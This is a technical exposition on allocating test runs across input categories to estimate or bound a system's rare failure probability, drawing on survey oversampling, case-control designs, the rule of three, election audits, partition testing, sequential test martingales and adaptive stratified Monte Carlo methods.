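Survey statisticians met this problem when they looked for people with an uncommon trait, such as a hearing defect. In *Sampling Rare Populations*, Kalton and Anderson (1986) review the methods and conclude that oversampling yields substantial gains only if the trait is highly concentrated in the oversampled strata and those strata contain a large part of all the people who have it. In an evaluation, a run that fails corresponds to a person with the trait, and a risky category corresponds to a district where the trait is common.

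Their calculations for a trait that 5% of people have show that large gains require a stratum with both a high rate of the trait and a large share of all cases. Suppose half the people in one stratum have the trait, ten times the average, but the stratum contains only half of all cases. The best allocation then cuts the variance by 15% compared with proportional allocation. If the stratum is twice as large and contains every case, the variance falls by 90%. If it contains 90% of the cases but its rate is only twice the average, the variance falls by 23%. The same conditions apply to estimating something about the people who have the trait, which for test runs might be the average severity of failures.

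For rare failures, both conditions fit into one formula. Let $s_h$ be stratum $h$'s share of all failures, so that $p_h=s_hP/w_h$. Then $w_h\sqrt{p_h}$ equals $\sqrt{w_h s_h P}$, and

$$\frac{\text{variance with the best allocation}}{\text{variance of plain sampling}}\approx\Big(\sum_h\sqrt{w_h s_h}\Big)^2 .$$

In *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, Kalton and Chen use the same expression for surveys of a minority. The expression equals 1 when failures are distributed across the strata in the same proportions as usage, and it is small only when the two distributions barely overlap.

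Oversampling a very small category can therefore reduce the variance by at most about that category's share of the failures. Suppose the evaluator can recognise D but cannot tell C from ordinary use. Inputs in D fail 480 times as often as the average input, but they produce only 48% of the failures, and the best allocation cuts the variance by 45%. Being able to recognise C as well raises the cut to 88%. So an evaluator who has identified one very dangerous category may gain more from finding the next one than from adjusting the number of runs in the first.

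In practice the gains in surveys are often modest. Kalton and Chen find that in 2010, 47% of Black Americans lived in census blocks at least 60% Black, and these blocks contained 7% of the population. Oversampling such areas could cut the variance of a survey of Black Americans by at most 44%. This assumes that a full interview costs no more than the short screening interview that establishes whether someone belongs to the group. The reduction falls to 12% if a full interview costs ten times as much as screening, and to 6% if it costs twenty times as much, because oversampling finds more people whom the survey must then interview in full.

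A similar drawback arises in testing if a cheap automatic check flags failures and an expert then reviews each one. But failures are so rare in the example that oversampling still helps. Suppose a run costs one unit, a review costs another 99, and the budget is 10,000 units. The optimal number of runs in D falls from 607 to 151. The relative error is 29%, compared with 70% for plain sampling on the same budget.

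Outdated data is a more serious concern. Kalton and Anderson note that investigators usually calculate sampling rates from old data, such as the last census, and that the trait has often become less concentrated since then. The gain is then smaller than planned, and Kalton and Chen warn that oversampling can even reduce precision. An evaluator who chooses which categories to oversample based on an earlier model's failures runs the same risk, since a new model may fail in other categories.

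### Large weights and misfiled inputs

Under proportional allocation, every failure adds 1/10,000 to the estimate. Under Neyman allocation, a failure in D adds 0.0000016 and one in A adds 0.9/5,760, or about 0.00016, which is three quarters of the true $P$. This sensitivity to a single failure in A is the main drawback of oversampling, and it grows quickly if the evaluator takes too many runs away from the category that looks safe. With only 500 runs in A, one failure there adds 0.0018, almost nine times the true $P$. This happens in only 0.5% of evaluations, and in the rest A adds nothing and the estimate is slightly too low on average.

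The danger is greater if some inputs are in the wrong category. Suppose the sorting rule puts a tenth of D's inputs in A, where they still fail 10% of the time. They make up only one in 9,000 of A's inputs, so a reader who checked a few hundred of A's inputs would probably find none of them. But they more than double A's failure rate, from one in 100,000 to one in 47,000, and account for just over half of A's failures. Each misfiled input that fails also counts 95 times as much as it would have in D.

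With the original allocation, the misfiling raises the relative error of the overall estimate from 24% to 30%. If A has only 500 runs, the relative error contributed by A alone rises from 61% to 89%, which is worse than the 69% from plain sampling without strata. The estimate remains unbiased in both cases, as long as the evaluator calculates the weights with the same sorting rule that assigns the test inputs.

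Business surveys regularly have this problem. Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont describe "stratum jumpers", firms that are in the wrong stratum because of errors or outdated records. A large firm in a stratum of small ones has a large value and may also have a large weight. They report that often 5% to 10% of units are jumpers, so a tenth of D is not an extreme assumption. Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of domain means from business surveys*, note that jumpers can make the weights vary extremely and skew the distribution of the estimates, especially in groups with few observations.

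Mistakes in the other direction increase the variance far less. If the evaluator doubled the size of D by adding harmless inputs from A, the lowest achievable variance would rise by about 5%. Moving a tenth of D's dangerous inputs into A would raise it by 57%, even if the evaluator then adjusted the allocation. Kalton and Anderson make the same point about screening. When the group that screens negative is large, even a small proportion of missed cases in it can be a sizeable part of the rare population, whereas false positives matter less. They suggest using a looser criterion for screening, which for test inputs means putting doubtful ones in the riskier category.

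Statisticians can also lower the variance after sampling. Winsorization, which Favre Martinoz and colleagues study, does this by reducing the value or weight of the most influential observations. It adds some bias, and a badly chosen threshold can make the total error worse than before. The crudest version, ignoring all failures in A, works only if A really is safe. In the example, it would underestimate $P$ by 4% but reduce the total error from 24% to 16%. If A instead failed once in 10,000 runs, ignoring it would hide 31% of the failures, and 5,760 runs of A would still show no failure more than half the time. For release decisions, where nobody can assume A is safe, the large weight is probably worth keeping.

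### Case-control sampling

Epidemiologists oversample differently, by selecting on the outcome. A case-control study takes people who already have a disease and a sample of those who don't, and compares their histories. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend this design to political scientists who study war. Their data have 303,814 records, one per pair of countries per year, and only 1,042 (0.34%) are of pairs at war. Researchers know which pairs fought, but measuring the possible causes for every pair is expensive. King and Zeng advise collecting data on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save about 99% of the variable costs of data collection.

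They suggest that researchers will seldom want more than two to five times as many non-events as events. A simple comparison of averages shows why. With $m$ events and $km$ non-events, and equal spread in both groups, the variance of the difference is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{km}=\frac{1}{m}\Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\Big).$$

At $k=5$ it is already within 20% of what an unlimited number of non-events would give.

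An evaluator can't choose test inputs this way, because nobody knows which runs will fail until they are over. The design is useful afterwards, for finding what failures have in common. After a plain sample of 480,700 runs with 100 failures, for example, experts could annotate the 100 failures and 500 of the successes, and skip the other 480,100 runs.

Such a sample contains no information about how often the system fails, since the evaluator fixed the proportion of failures. King and Zeng therefore bring in the true proportion, $\tau$, from outside. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds of an event as a constant plus effects of the explanatory variables. If the model is right, selecting on the outcome distorts only the constant, and the researcher corrects it by subtracting

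$$\ln\Big[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\Big],$$

where $\bar y$ is the proportion of events in the sample. With 100 failures and 500 successes, the uncorrected model would overstate the odds of failure by a factor of about 960.

The alternative is to weight each event by $\tau/\bar y$ and each non-event by $(1-\tau)/(1-\bar y)$, which is inverse-probability weighting again. Weighting is somewhat less efficient if the model is right but more robust if it is wrong. With weighting, however, the usual method of calculating standard errors is severely biased.

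Both corrections require a random sample or a complete count of each of the two groups. King and Zeng give the example of wrongly comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. This is a mistake because the patients also differ in having sought out the right doctor and the right test. An evaluator would make the same mistake by comparing user-reported failures with successes from a random log.

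### Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling

A recent result supports oversampling small strata even when they are no riskier than the others. Ho, Owen and Pan (2026), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable*, study sampling with points spread evenly over the input space instead of drawn independently. These points leave fewer gaps and clusters, so the error can shrink faster as their number grows. With independent runs, the variance of a stratum's estimate falls as $1/n_h$. For evenly spread points, Ho and colleagues model it as $\tau_h n_h^{-\rho}$, where $\tau_h$ is now a constant that measures how variable the stratum is, and $\rho$ can reach about 3 for very smooth problems.

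If errors in different strata are uncorrelated, the evaluator minimises $\sum_h w_h^2\tau_h n_h^{-\rho}$. The same Lagrange argument as for Neyman allocation gives

$$n_h\propto\big(w_h\sqrt{\tau_h}\big)^{2/(\rho+1)} .$$

At $\rho=1$ this is Neyman's rule. For larger $\rho$ the exponent is below 1, which brings the shares closer together. If all strata are equally variable, the best number of runs is proportional to $w_h^{2/3}$ at $\rho=2$ and to $\sqrt{w_h}$ at $\rho=3$. With the weights from the four-category example, D's share would be 0.1% at $\rho=1$, 0.8% at $\rho=2$ and 2.3% at $\rho=3$.

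When the error falls quickly, further runs soon barely improve a large stratum's estimate, but they can still greatly improve the estimate for a small stratum that has had few runs. The small stratum therefore gets extra runs because of its size, regardless of how rare its failures are. Neyman allocation, by contrast, oversamples D because its outcomes vary more.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea on a model of river flooding with four scenarios, an ordinary one with probability 0.95 and three adverse ones with probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Oversampling the adverse scenarios gave a lower variance than evenly spread points in natural proportions. The method suits this model because flood depth is a smooth function of a few continuous quantities, such as flow rate. A pass-or-fail outcome is not smooth, since it jumps from 0 to 1. In a model of an energy utility's oil inventory, which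 also has discontinuities, the variance fell only about as fast as $n^{-1.15}$. An evaluator who draws prompts independently from logs has $\rho=1$ and should use Neyman's rule.

Ho and colleagues also prove a result that does apply to independent runs. If nothing is known about how variable the strata are, an equal split minimises the worst-case ratio of the variance to that of a better allocation. For four strata and 10,000 independent runs, this ratio is almost exactly 4, and no other fixed allocation can guarantee a lower one.

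## Upper limits on the failure probability when few or no failures appear

If no run fails in any stratum, the stratified estimate and the standard error calculated from the data are both zero. They are zero whether there were ten runs or ten million, even though ten million runs without a failure are much stronger evidence that failures are rare.

The estimated variance can mislead in the same way when the sample happens to miss the rare values. In *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) apply the textbook stratified t-test to two identical strata in which 99% of values are about 0.505 and 1% are zero, so the true mean is exactly 0.5. With 20 draws from each stratum, the sample contains no zeros 67% of the time. All 40 values are then equal, so the estimated variance is zero and the test wrongly concludes that the mean is above 0.5, even though its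 error rate is supposed to be 5%.

An upper confidence limit is the largest value of $P$ for which the observed results would still be plausible, and it doesn't rely on the observed variance. The procedure for computing a 95% upper limit gives a value at or above the true $P$ in at least 95% of evaluations, whatever $P$ is. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that $P$ lies below the particular number obtained, a claim that would require a prior distribution for $P$.

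### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ runs at natural frequencies and none fails. The probability of such a record is $(1-P)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving for $P$ gives the limit

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is $-2.996$. This is the rule of three. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, a review of research on software testing, give the exact form for any error level. After 10,000 clean runs the limit is 0.0003. If one, two or three runs fail, the 3 becomes 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8.

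To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 runs, a tenth of that rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

### A joint limit for all strata

With strata, a clean record has probability $\prod_h(1-p_h)^{n_h}$. Many combinations of failure probabilities make this at least 5%, and the upper limit is the largest overall $P$ among them:

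$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_h w_h p_h\quad\text{subject to}\quad\prod_h(1-p_h)^{n_h}\ge 0.05 .$$

For small $p_h$, taking logarithms turns the constraint into $\sum_h n_h p_h\le 3$. A clean record is thus compatible with up to three expected failures, and the worst case places them where they add most to $P$. One expected failure in stratum $h$ means $p_h=1/n_h$, which adds $w_h/n_h$. All three therefore go to the stratum with the largest ratio, and the limit is

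$$U\approx 3\,\max_h\frac{w_h}{n_h}.$$

Proportional allocation minimizes the largest ratio $w_h/n_h$. The average of these ratios, weighted by $n_h$, is always $1/n$, so the largest is at least $1/n$ and equals it only when all the ratios are the same. Proportional allocation makes them the same, so the limit is $3/n$, as for a simple random sample of size $n$.

The table gives the upper limits after 10,000 failure-free runs with the weights from the four-category example. The last column uses a cruder method, explained below.

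| Allocation | Runs in A | Joint limit | Sum of separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00165 |
| Neyman | 5,760 | 0.00047 | 0.00093 |
| Equal | 2,500 | 0.00108 | 0.00174 |
| Square root of weight | 6,899 | 0.00039 | 0.00082 |

Under proportional allocation, all four categories have the same ratio of weight to runs. In the other rows, category A has the largest ratio, so it sets the joint limit. Splitting 10,000 runs equally gives the same limit as allocating 2,778 runs proportionally.

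Election auditors face the same problem when they recount a sample of precincts by hand to check that the reported winner won. Stark (2008), in *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, considers every way that enough errors to change the result could be spread over the precincts, and uses the one the sample would be most likely to miss. If counties sample at different rates, a valid but cautious method treats them all as if they had sampled at the lowest rate. Minnesota audited 202 of its 4,123 precincts after the 2006 Senate election, at rates that varied from 23.8% in one county to 1.9% in Hennepin, the largest county. By this method, the 202 precincts count as only about 80.

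### Adding separate limits

A simpler method is to calculate an upper limit for each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's weight and add the results. For all four limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence level of 98.7%. Under proportional allocation the sum is 0.00165, more than five times the joint limit.

Spertus and colleagues identify two sources of waste. The method computes a separate upper limit on each stratum's failure probability, although the evaluator only needs a limit on the weighted sum. It also requires strong evidence from every stratum, whereas a joint test can combine weak evidence from several. If the failure probabilities in all four categories equaled their separate limits, the chance of observing no failures under proportional allocation would be about 1 in 40 million.

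*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) applies the joint approach to elections in which counties use different voting equipment, a problem Colorado faced in its statewide contests. The method tests every possible division of the errors between strata, and auditors confirm the result only if the data rule out all of them. In the paper's numerical examples, the method needed far fewer ballots than earlier ones.

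The choice of method also changes the best allocation. The sum of separate limits is roughly proportional to $\sum_h w_h/n_h$, which is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w_h}$. By this measure, proportional allocation is much worse than Neyman allocation because D's limit is based on only ten runs. An evaluator who has to report a limit for every category therefore has good reason to move runs from A to D. This reason doesn't apply to an evaluator who needs only the overall limit, because summing separate limits is the wrong calculation for that purpose.

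### The worst-case variance

Proportional allocation is also the safest choice for the variance when the evaluator has no idea where the failures are. Since $1-p_h$ is at most 1,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)\le\sum_h\frac{w_h}{n_h}\,w_h p_h\le P\,\max_h\frac{w_h}{n_h}.$$

When failures are rare and all of them are in the stratum with the largest ratio, the variance is very close to this bound. The worst-case variance is about $P/n$ for proportional allocation, $1.56P/n$ for the Neyman shares in the example, and $3.6P/n$ for an equal split.

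Ho, Owen and Pan show that an equal split is the safest choice when the failure probabilities are unknown. Their result is consistent with the bound above because they measure how much worse each allocation is than the best one for the same failure probabilities, whereas the bound is on the variance itself.

### When some strata show failures

The example system would rarely produce a clean record, and under Neyman allocation almost never. A and B, however, usually show no failures.

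Suppose sampling under Neyman allocation finds 61 failures in D, 18 in C and none elsewhere. The estimate is 0.00019. The usual 95% limit adds 1.645 standard errors, which gives 0.00023, but this doesn't account for failures in A that the sample may have missed. A valid 95% limit can combine a 96% joint limit for A and B, about 0.00050, with a 99% limit for the contribution of C and D, about 0.00025. The total is 0.00075, more than three times the usual limit.

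Proportional allocation would typically produce two failures in total, which gives an upper limit of 6.3/10,000, or 0.00063. Neyman allocation is far better for estimating $P$, but it loses this advantage for an upper limit because most of the uncertainty in the limit comes from stratum A, where Neyman allocation does fewer runs.

### Partition testing against random testing

Software engineers argued for two decades over a similar question, whether to use partition testing or random testing. In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into subdomains and takes some tests from each. In random testing, the tester draws from all inputs at once. Chen and colleagues trace the dispute to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for the final testing of a program.

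Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984 and found partition testing only slightly better at revealing at least one failure. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions and mostly reached the same conclusion. In Duran and Ntafos's case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. Making each subdomain more uniform hardly helped. Partition testing gained a clear advantage only when it put extra tests where failures were likely, which requires knowing where they are likely.

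Hamlet and Taylor also separate two aims that testers often confuse: finding failures, which calls for strange inputs, and gaining confidence in everyday performance, which calls for inputs that imitate everyday use. For the second aim, they call partitioning a "divide and founder" strategy, because a tester who has to certify each subdomain separately must hold each part to a stricter standard than the whole. Adding separate limits is wasteful in the same way.

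Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced simulation with a formal analysis. One of their results, as Chen and colleagues report it, is that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all subdomains are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to subdomains of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. The proof takes one line. With $n_h=nw_h$, the chance of missing every failure is

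$$\prod_h(1-p_h)^{nw_h}\le\Big(\sum_h w_h(1-p_h)\Big)^n=(1-P)^n,$$

because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. The right-hand side is the chance that random testing misses them all. The same inequality explains why the rule of three still holds for a clean record under proportional allocation.

Chen and Yu also proved that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program, because all the failures might be in a stratum that gets less than its natural share. Suppose that $P$ is 0.0003 and every failure is in category A. With 10,000 runs, the chance of finding at least one failure is 95% under proportional allocation, 85% under the Neyman shares and 57% under an equal split.

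The guarantee assumes independent draws and can narrowly fail when each item can be drawn only once. In Stark's example, two counties have 50 precincts each, and each county has one badly miscounted precinct. Auditing 40 precincts per county misses both bad precincts 4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a random sample of 80 from all 100.

Proportional sampling is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing, but it may not do much better. Chen and colleagues report that in tests on programs with planted errors, a version with one test in each of $n$ equal subdomains did about 7.5% better than random testing on average, and 27% better at most. They deny ever calling proportional sampling optimal. They recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and say it doesn't suit those willing to take more risk for better results.

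The debate has never been entirely settled. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some of the earlier conclusions against partition testing were wrong. Proportional sampling is still in use. *PSALM* (2025) adapts it to metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent, and proves that the adapted method is never worse than random selection, however the tester draws the partition.

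### Reasons to depart from proportional allocation

All these results assume that the evaluator has no prior knowledge about the strata. Such knowledge can improve the results, and its simplest useful form is a firm limit on one stratum's failure probability.

Suppose the evaluator knows that A's failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. A's contribution to $P$ is then at most 0.00009, without testing A. If all 10,000 runs go to the other three categories in proportion to their weights and none fails, the upper limit on their contribution is 3 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.00003. The overall limit is 0.00012. Proportional allocation across all four categories would still give a limit of 0.00030, because the three expected failures could all be in B, C and D, where the prior limit doesn't apply.

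A prior limit on the failure probability in A helps only if it is below $3/n$, here 0.0003. Above that value, it is best to ignore the limit and sample proportionally. Below it, the best choice is to do no runs in A, and the overall limit is then only as reliable as the assumption about A. Some limits in elections are firm, since the error in a precinct can't exceed what the number of possible votes allows. Some election studies assumed a tighter limit, that an error above 40% of a precinct's votes would be noticed without an audit. Stark finds this hard to justify. An evaluator who relies on an older model's clean record in A makes a similar assumption.

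A Bayesian prior expresses softer knowledge. One convenient form treats what the evaluator knows about stratum $h$ as equivalent to $b_h$ earlier clean runs. After $n_h$ further clean runs, the expected failure probability there is $1/(b_h+n_h)$, so the expected overall probability is

$$\sum_h\frac{w_h}{b_h+n_h}.$$

The expected $P$ is smallest when $b_h+n_h$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w_h}$. A flat prior, under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, corresponds to $b_h=2$. With flat priors in all four strata and 10,000 runs without a failure, the expected $P$ is 0.00038 under proportional allocation and 0.00019 under the square-root rule. The worst-case limit depends only on the most exposed stratum, whereas the expectation adds up the uncertainty in all of them, including stratum D, which has ten runs.

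If prior knowledge about A is worth 20,000 clean runs, the best division is 700 runs in A, 6,544 in B, 2,068 in C and 688 in D. The expected $P$ falls to 0.00006, compared with 0.00031 under proportional allocation. However, using a flat prior means assuming that a category fails half the time on average and that the failure rates of different categories are unrelated. An evaluator who believes neither assumption shouldn't rely on the resulting allocation.

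Uncertainty about the weights is another good reason to oversample. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, a study of sampling designs for comparing systems across categories, Hait (2026) examines how well one sample can serve several possible patterns of use. Sampling each category in proportion to its largest weight under any of these patterns minimizes the largest ratio of weight to sampling share.

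Suppose D's share of use in the example could turn out to be 1% instead of 0.1%, with A's share falling to 89.1%. Hait's rule gives D 99 runs instead of 10. If no run fails, the joint limit is 0.000302 under either pattern of use, less than 1% above the limit for proportional allocation with known weights. If the evaluator had given D only ten runs and its share then rose to 1%, the limit would be 0.0026. A few extra runs in rare but dangerous categories therefore guard against a change in use while raising the limit very little.

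### Stopping early and choosing strata along the way

The limits so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance, but many evaluators would rather look at the results as they come in. For example, an evaluator who wants to show that $P$ is below a threshold $T$ might stop after $3/T$ runs if none has failed. Otherwise, the evaluator continues to $4.7/T$ runs in total and allows one failure, then to $6.3/T$ with two, and then to $7.8/T$ with three. Each check on its own has an error rate of 5%, but a system with $P$ exactly equal to $T$ passes one of the four 11% of the time.

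Test supermartingales solve this problem. Hendriks (2021), in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables*, explains them as a gambler's fortune. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that $P$ is at least $T$, on terms that are fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true. Before each run, the gambler stakes a fraction $c$ of the current fortune. A clean run multiplies the fortune by

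$$1+\frac{cT}{1-T},$$

and a failure multiplies it by $1-c$. If the hypothesis is true, the fortune doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and reject the hypothesis as soon as the fortune reaches 20.

Staking everything ($c=1$) reproduces the rule of three. With $T=0.0003$, the fortune reaches 20 after about 10,000 clean runs, but a single failure reduces it to zero. Lowering the stake to $c=0.5$ raises the requirement to about 20,000 clean runs, but each failure adds only 4,600 more. A smaller $c$ is therefore better for an evaluator who expects a few failures, although the test takes longer.

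When there are several strata, Spertus and colleagues run one such game for every combination of stratum failure probabilities that would put $P$ at $T$ or above. In each game they multiply the fortunes from the separate strata. They reject the hypothesis that $P$ is at least $T$ only when this product has reached 20 in every game. If the gambler stakes everything and no run fails, the method gives exactly the joint limit derived above.

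The evaluator may also use earlier results to decide which stratum to sample next. The bets stay fair as long as the evaluator fixes both the stratum and the stake before knowing the outcome. Adaptive sampling can bias an ordinary point estimate, but it doesn't invalidate these limits.

Choosing strata efficiently is harder than choosing them validly. The quickest way to reject any one combination of failure probabilities is to sample the stratum where the fortune grows fastest. That stratum differs between combinations, however, and sampling the best one for each can multiply the total number of runs by up to the number of strata. Spertus and colleagues therefore also tested a "greedy" rule, which always targets the combination that is currently hardest to reject. In their simulations, it usually did about as well as sampling the strata in turn.

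When no failures have appeared, the greedy method leads back to proportional allocation. The combination that is hardest to reject puts all the failures in the stratum with the largest $w_h/n_h$, so the method adds the next run there. Repeating this step keeps the ratios as equal as possible. Chen and colleagues describe the same procedure for software tests, which starts with one test in each subdomain and then keeps adding tests to the subdomain with the lowest sampling rate.

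The stakes matter at least as much as the order of sampling. In simulated election audits with two strata of 200 ballots each and no counting errors, one version of the test of Spertus and colleagues reached the cap of 400 ballots when it used the same stakes for all combinations. When the stakes were adjusted separately for 100 groups of combinations, it needed 57 ballots on average, but the calculation took 20 seconds instead of less than one. They also show that a test with constant stakes and strict alternation between strata can fail to ever reach a conclusion.

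Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study the related question of whether a machine-learning system is going wrong in any of several data streams. Multiplying the streams' fortunes detects a problem quickly if it appears in many streams. If it appears in only a few, losses in the others can cancel the gains, and it is safer to compare the largest single fortune with a stricter threshold. They recommend a test that balances the two approaches.

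An evaluator who needs only the overall figure can avoid most of these complications by pooling the strata, which means drawing each run's category at random according to the weights and using a single game for the whole stream. Hait compares this with keeping a separate, continuously valid interval for each stratum. In a simplified case with $J$ equal strata, the separate intervals make the overall interval at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide, so reaching a decision takes at least about $J$ times as many runs. The extra runs can be worthwhile if the evaluator has to report on each category or may need to change the weights later.

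Hait adds that with separate intervals the evaluator must never stop sampling any stratum that has positive weight. The same is true of the joint limit for a clean record. If the evaluator stops sampling A after 1,000 runs, the limit on $P$ can't fall below 0.0027, however many clean runs there are in the other three categories.

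## Learning the allocation while sampling

Neyman's formula needs the standard deviation of every stratum, which depends on the failure probability the evaluator is trying to estimate. Evaluators usually handle this by using early runs to decide how to allocate later ones. This works well when every stratum soon shows some variation, but a stratum with no failures yet has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it appears to need no more runs.

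### A pilot and a main round

The simplest method, called the plug-in rule, has two rounds. In the first, the pilot, the evaluator gives each stratum a few runs and calculates the observed standard deviations. In the second, the evaluator puts these into Neyman's formula as if they were the true ones, then divides the remaining runs so that each stratum's total, including its pilot runs, comes as close as possible to the share the formula gives.

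*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) studies pilots for experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. The two groups correspond to strata. Of 10,905 economics trials registered between 2016 and 2025, 991 reported a pilot, but only 24 reported using it to decide how many people to assign to each group. The median pilot had about 300 observations, and about a tenth had fewer than 30.

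Allocating from a small pilot can be worse than splitting the sample equally. Yamin simulated designs based on four field experiments and measured how far each rule's variance exceeded the minimum. With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule's average excess was infinite in six of nine cases, while an equal split never exceeded the minimum by more than 5.6%. If all pilot outcomes in a group are equal, the plug-in rule assigns nobody to that group in the main round, and the experiment can't estimate the group's average.

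Yamin instead proposes calculating a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and putting its midpoint into Neyman's formula. After a small pilot, the intervals are wide and the split stays close to equal. As the intervals narrow, the split moves towards the optimum. In the simulations, this rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than an equal split. With a pilot of 500, it achieved 47% of the possible gain in the stratified design, compared with 31% for the plug-in rule. Yamin suggests a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$ observations, which is 100 out of 1,000 or 464 out of 10,000.

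### Updating the shares in rounds

A single pilot ignores everything that the main round reveals about the standard deviations. Jourdain and Etoré (2014), in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods*, describe an algorithm, first published in 2010, that updates the shares repeatedly. Each round has these steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation in each stratum from all runs so far. In the first round, set them all to 1, which makes that round nearly proportional.
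2. Give every stratum one run.
3. Divide the rest of the round's runs in proportion to weight times estimated standard deviation. If all the estimates are zero, divide them in proportion to weight.
4. Do the runs and update the overall estimate, which uses the data from every round.

A second version of step 3 allocates the new runs to minimise the estimated variance at the end of the round, counting the runs each stratum already has. This corrects earlier misallocations faster.

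The one compulsory run keeps the number of runs in every stratum growing, so the estimated standard deviations converge to the true ones. Jourdain and Etoré prove that the estimate is then approximately normal in large samples, with variance $(\sum_h w_h\sigma_h)^2/n$. This is the minimum variance the evaluator could have achieved by knowing the standard deviations from the start. The proof requires the number of rounds to become negligible relative to the number of runs.

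In a toy problem with ten equally likely strata, the algorithm reduced the product of variance and computing time by only 17% compared with proportional allocation. The gains were much larger for Asian options, which are financial contracts whose payoff depends on an average price. With a million simulations in three rounds and 100 strata, proportional allocation had 1.6 to 61 times the algorithm's variance for call options and 58 to 249 times for put options.

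For one of the put options, about 90% of the strata had an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the algorithm gave them hardly any further runs. Jourdain and Etoré used the pricing formula to show that this was safe, because the payoff in those strata is always zero. An evaluator who sees no failures in category A has no such formula to confirm that failures can't occur there.

### Sampling by optimistic standard deviation

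*Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo* (Carpentier and Munos, 2011) treats the problem as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown properties. The algorithm has to decide how many runs to give each stratum, and every stratum needs some. Other bandit algorithms usually look for the single option with the highest average payoff, and some look for the one with the heaviest tail.

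Their algorithm, MC-UCB (for Monte Carlo upper confidence bound), starts with two runs in each stratum. It then chooses one run at a time, always in the stratum with the largest value of

$$B_h=\frac{w_h}{n_h}\Big(\hat\sigma_h+\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{n_h}}\Big),$$

where $\hat\sigma_h$ is the observed standard deviation and $n_h$ the number of runs so far. Without the second term in the brackets, the rule would keep $w_h\hat\sigma_h/n_h$ equal across strata, which is Neyman allocation with estimated values. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It turns the estimate into an upper confidence limit, and it shrinks as the stratum gets more runs. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Carpentier, Munos and Antos (2015), in *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling*, suggest $\beta=\sqrt{5\ln n}$, where $n$ is the total budget. With 10,000 runs, $\beta$ is 6.8.

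The theory bounds the regret, which is the algorithm's error minus the minimum variance. The minimum variance shrinks as $1/n$, so the algorithm is nearly optimal for large $n$ if its regret shrinks faster than $1/n$. The table gives the bounds for $K$ strata, without logarithmic factors, where $\lambda$ is the smallest share of samples that any stratum receives under the optimal allocation. The middle row is from *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (Carpentier and Munos, 2012).

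| Year | Error measured | Bound that depends on $\lambda$ | Bound for any $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Weighted sum of the strata's squared errors | $\lambda^{-5/2}n^{-3/2}$ | $K n^{-4/3}$ |
| 2012 | Variance formula, averaged over the sample sizes | – | $K^{1/3}n^{-4/3}$ |
| 2015 | Squared error of the overall estimate | $n^{-3/2}$ times a power of $1/\lambda$ | $n^{-7/6}$ times powers of $K$ and $1/\min_h w_h$ |

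The bounds in the third column are better for large budgets, and those in the last column for small ones. A two-round design can achieve either rate but not both. Carpentier and colleagues note that a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$ runs suits the worst case, whereas one of about $n/\ln n$ runs suits a large budget. MC-UCB adjusts how much it explores to suit the problem.

The 2012 paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on $K^{1/3}n^{-4/3}$ in the worst case. In the proof, half of the strata fail 50% of the time, and the others fail at low rates that differ by a factor of three. The budget is too small to tell the low rates apart, so any algorithm gives many of these low-rate strata the wrong number of runs. For four strata and 10,000 runs, the low rates would be around 0.5%, ignoring constants, which is far higher than the failure rates of A and B in the four-category example.

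At this budget the bounds are too loose to be useful in the example. Even the tightest version, with $\beta=6.8$, allows a regret more than 1,000 times the minimum variance.

Carpentier and Munos tested MC-UCB by pricing an Asian option at three strike prices, with five equal strata and 100,000 simulations. MC-UCB's regret was 35 to 41 times smaller than that of proportional allocation and about seven to eight times smaller than that of Jourdain and Etoré's algorithm, but only 6% to 12% smaller than that of GAFS-WL. GAFS-WL, from a 2009 master's thesis by Varun Grover, gives every stratum $\sqrt n$ runs and then follows the plug-in rule. Carpentier and Munos concede that MC-UCB's small advantage over it may come from tuning.

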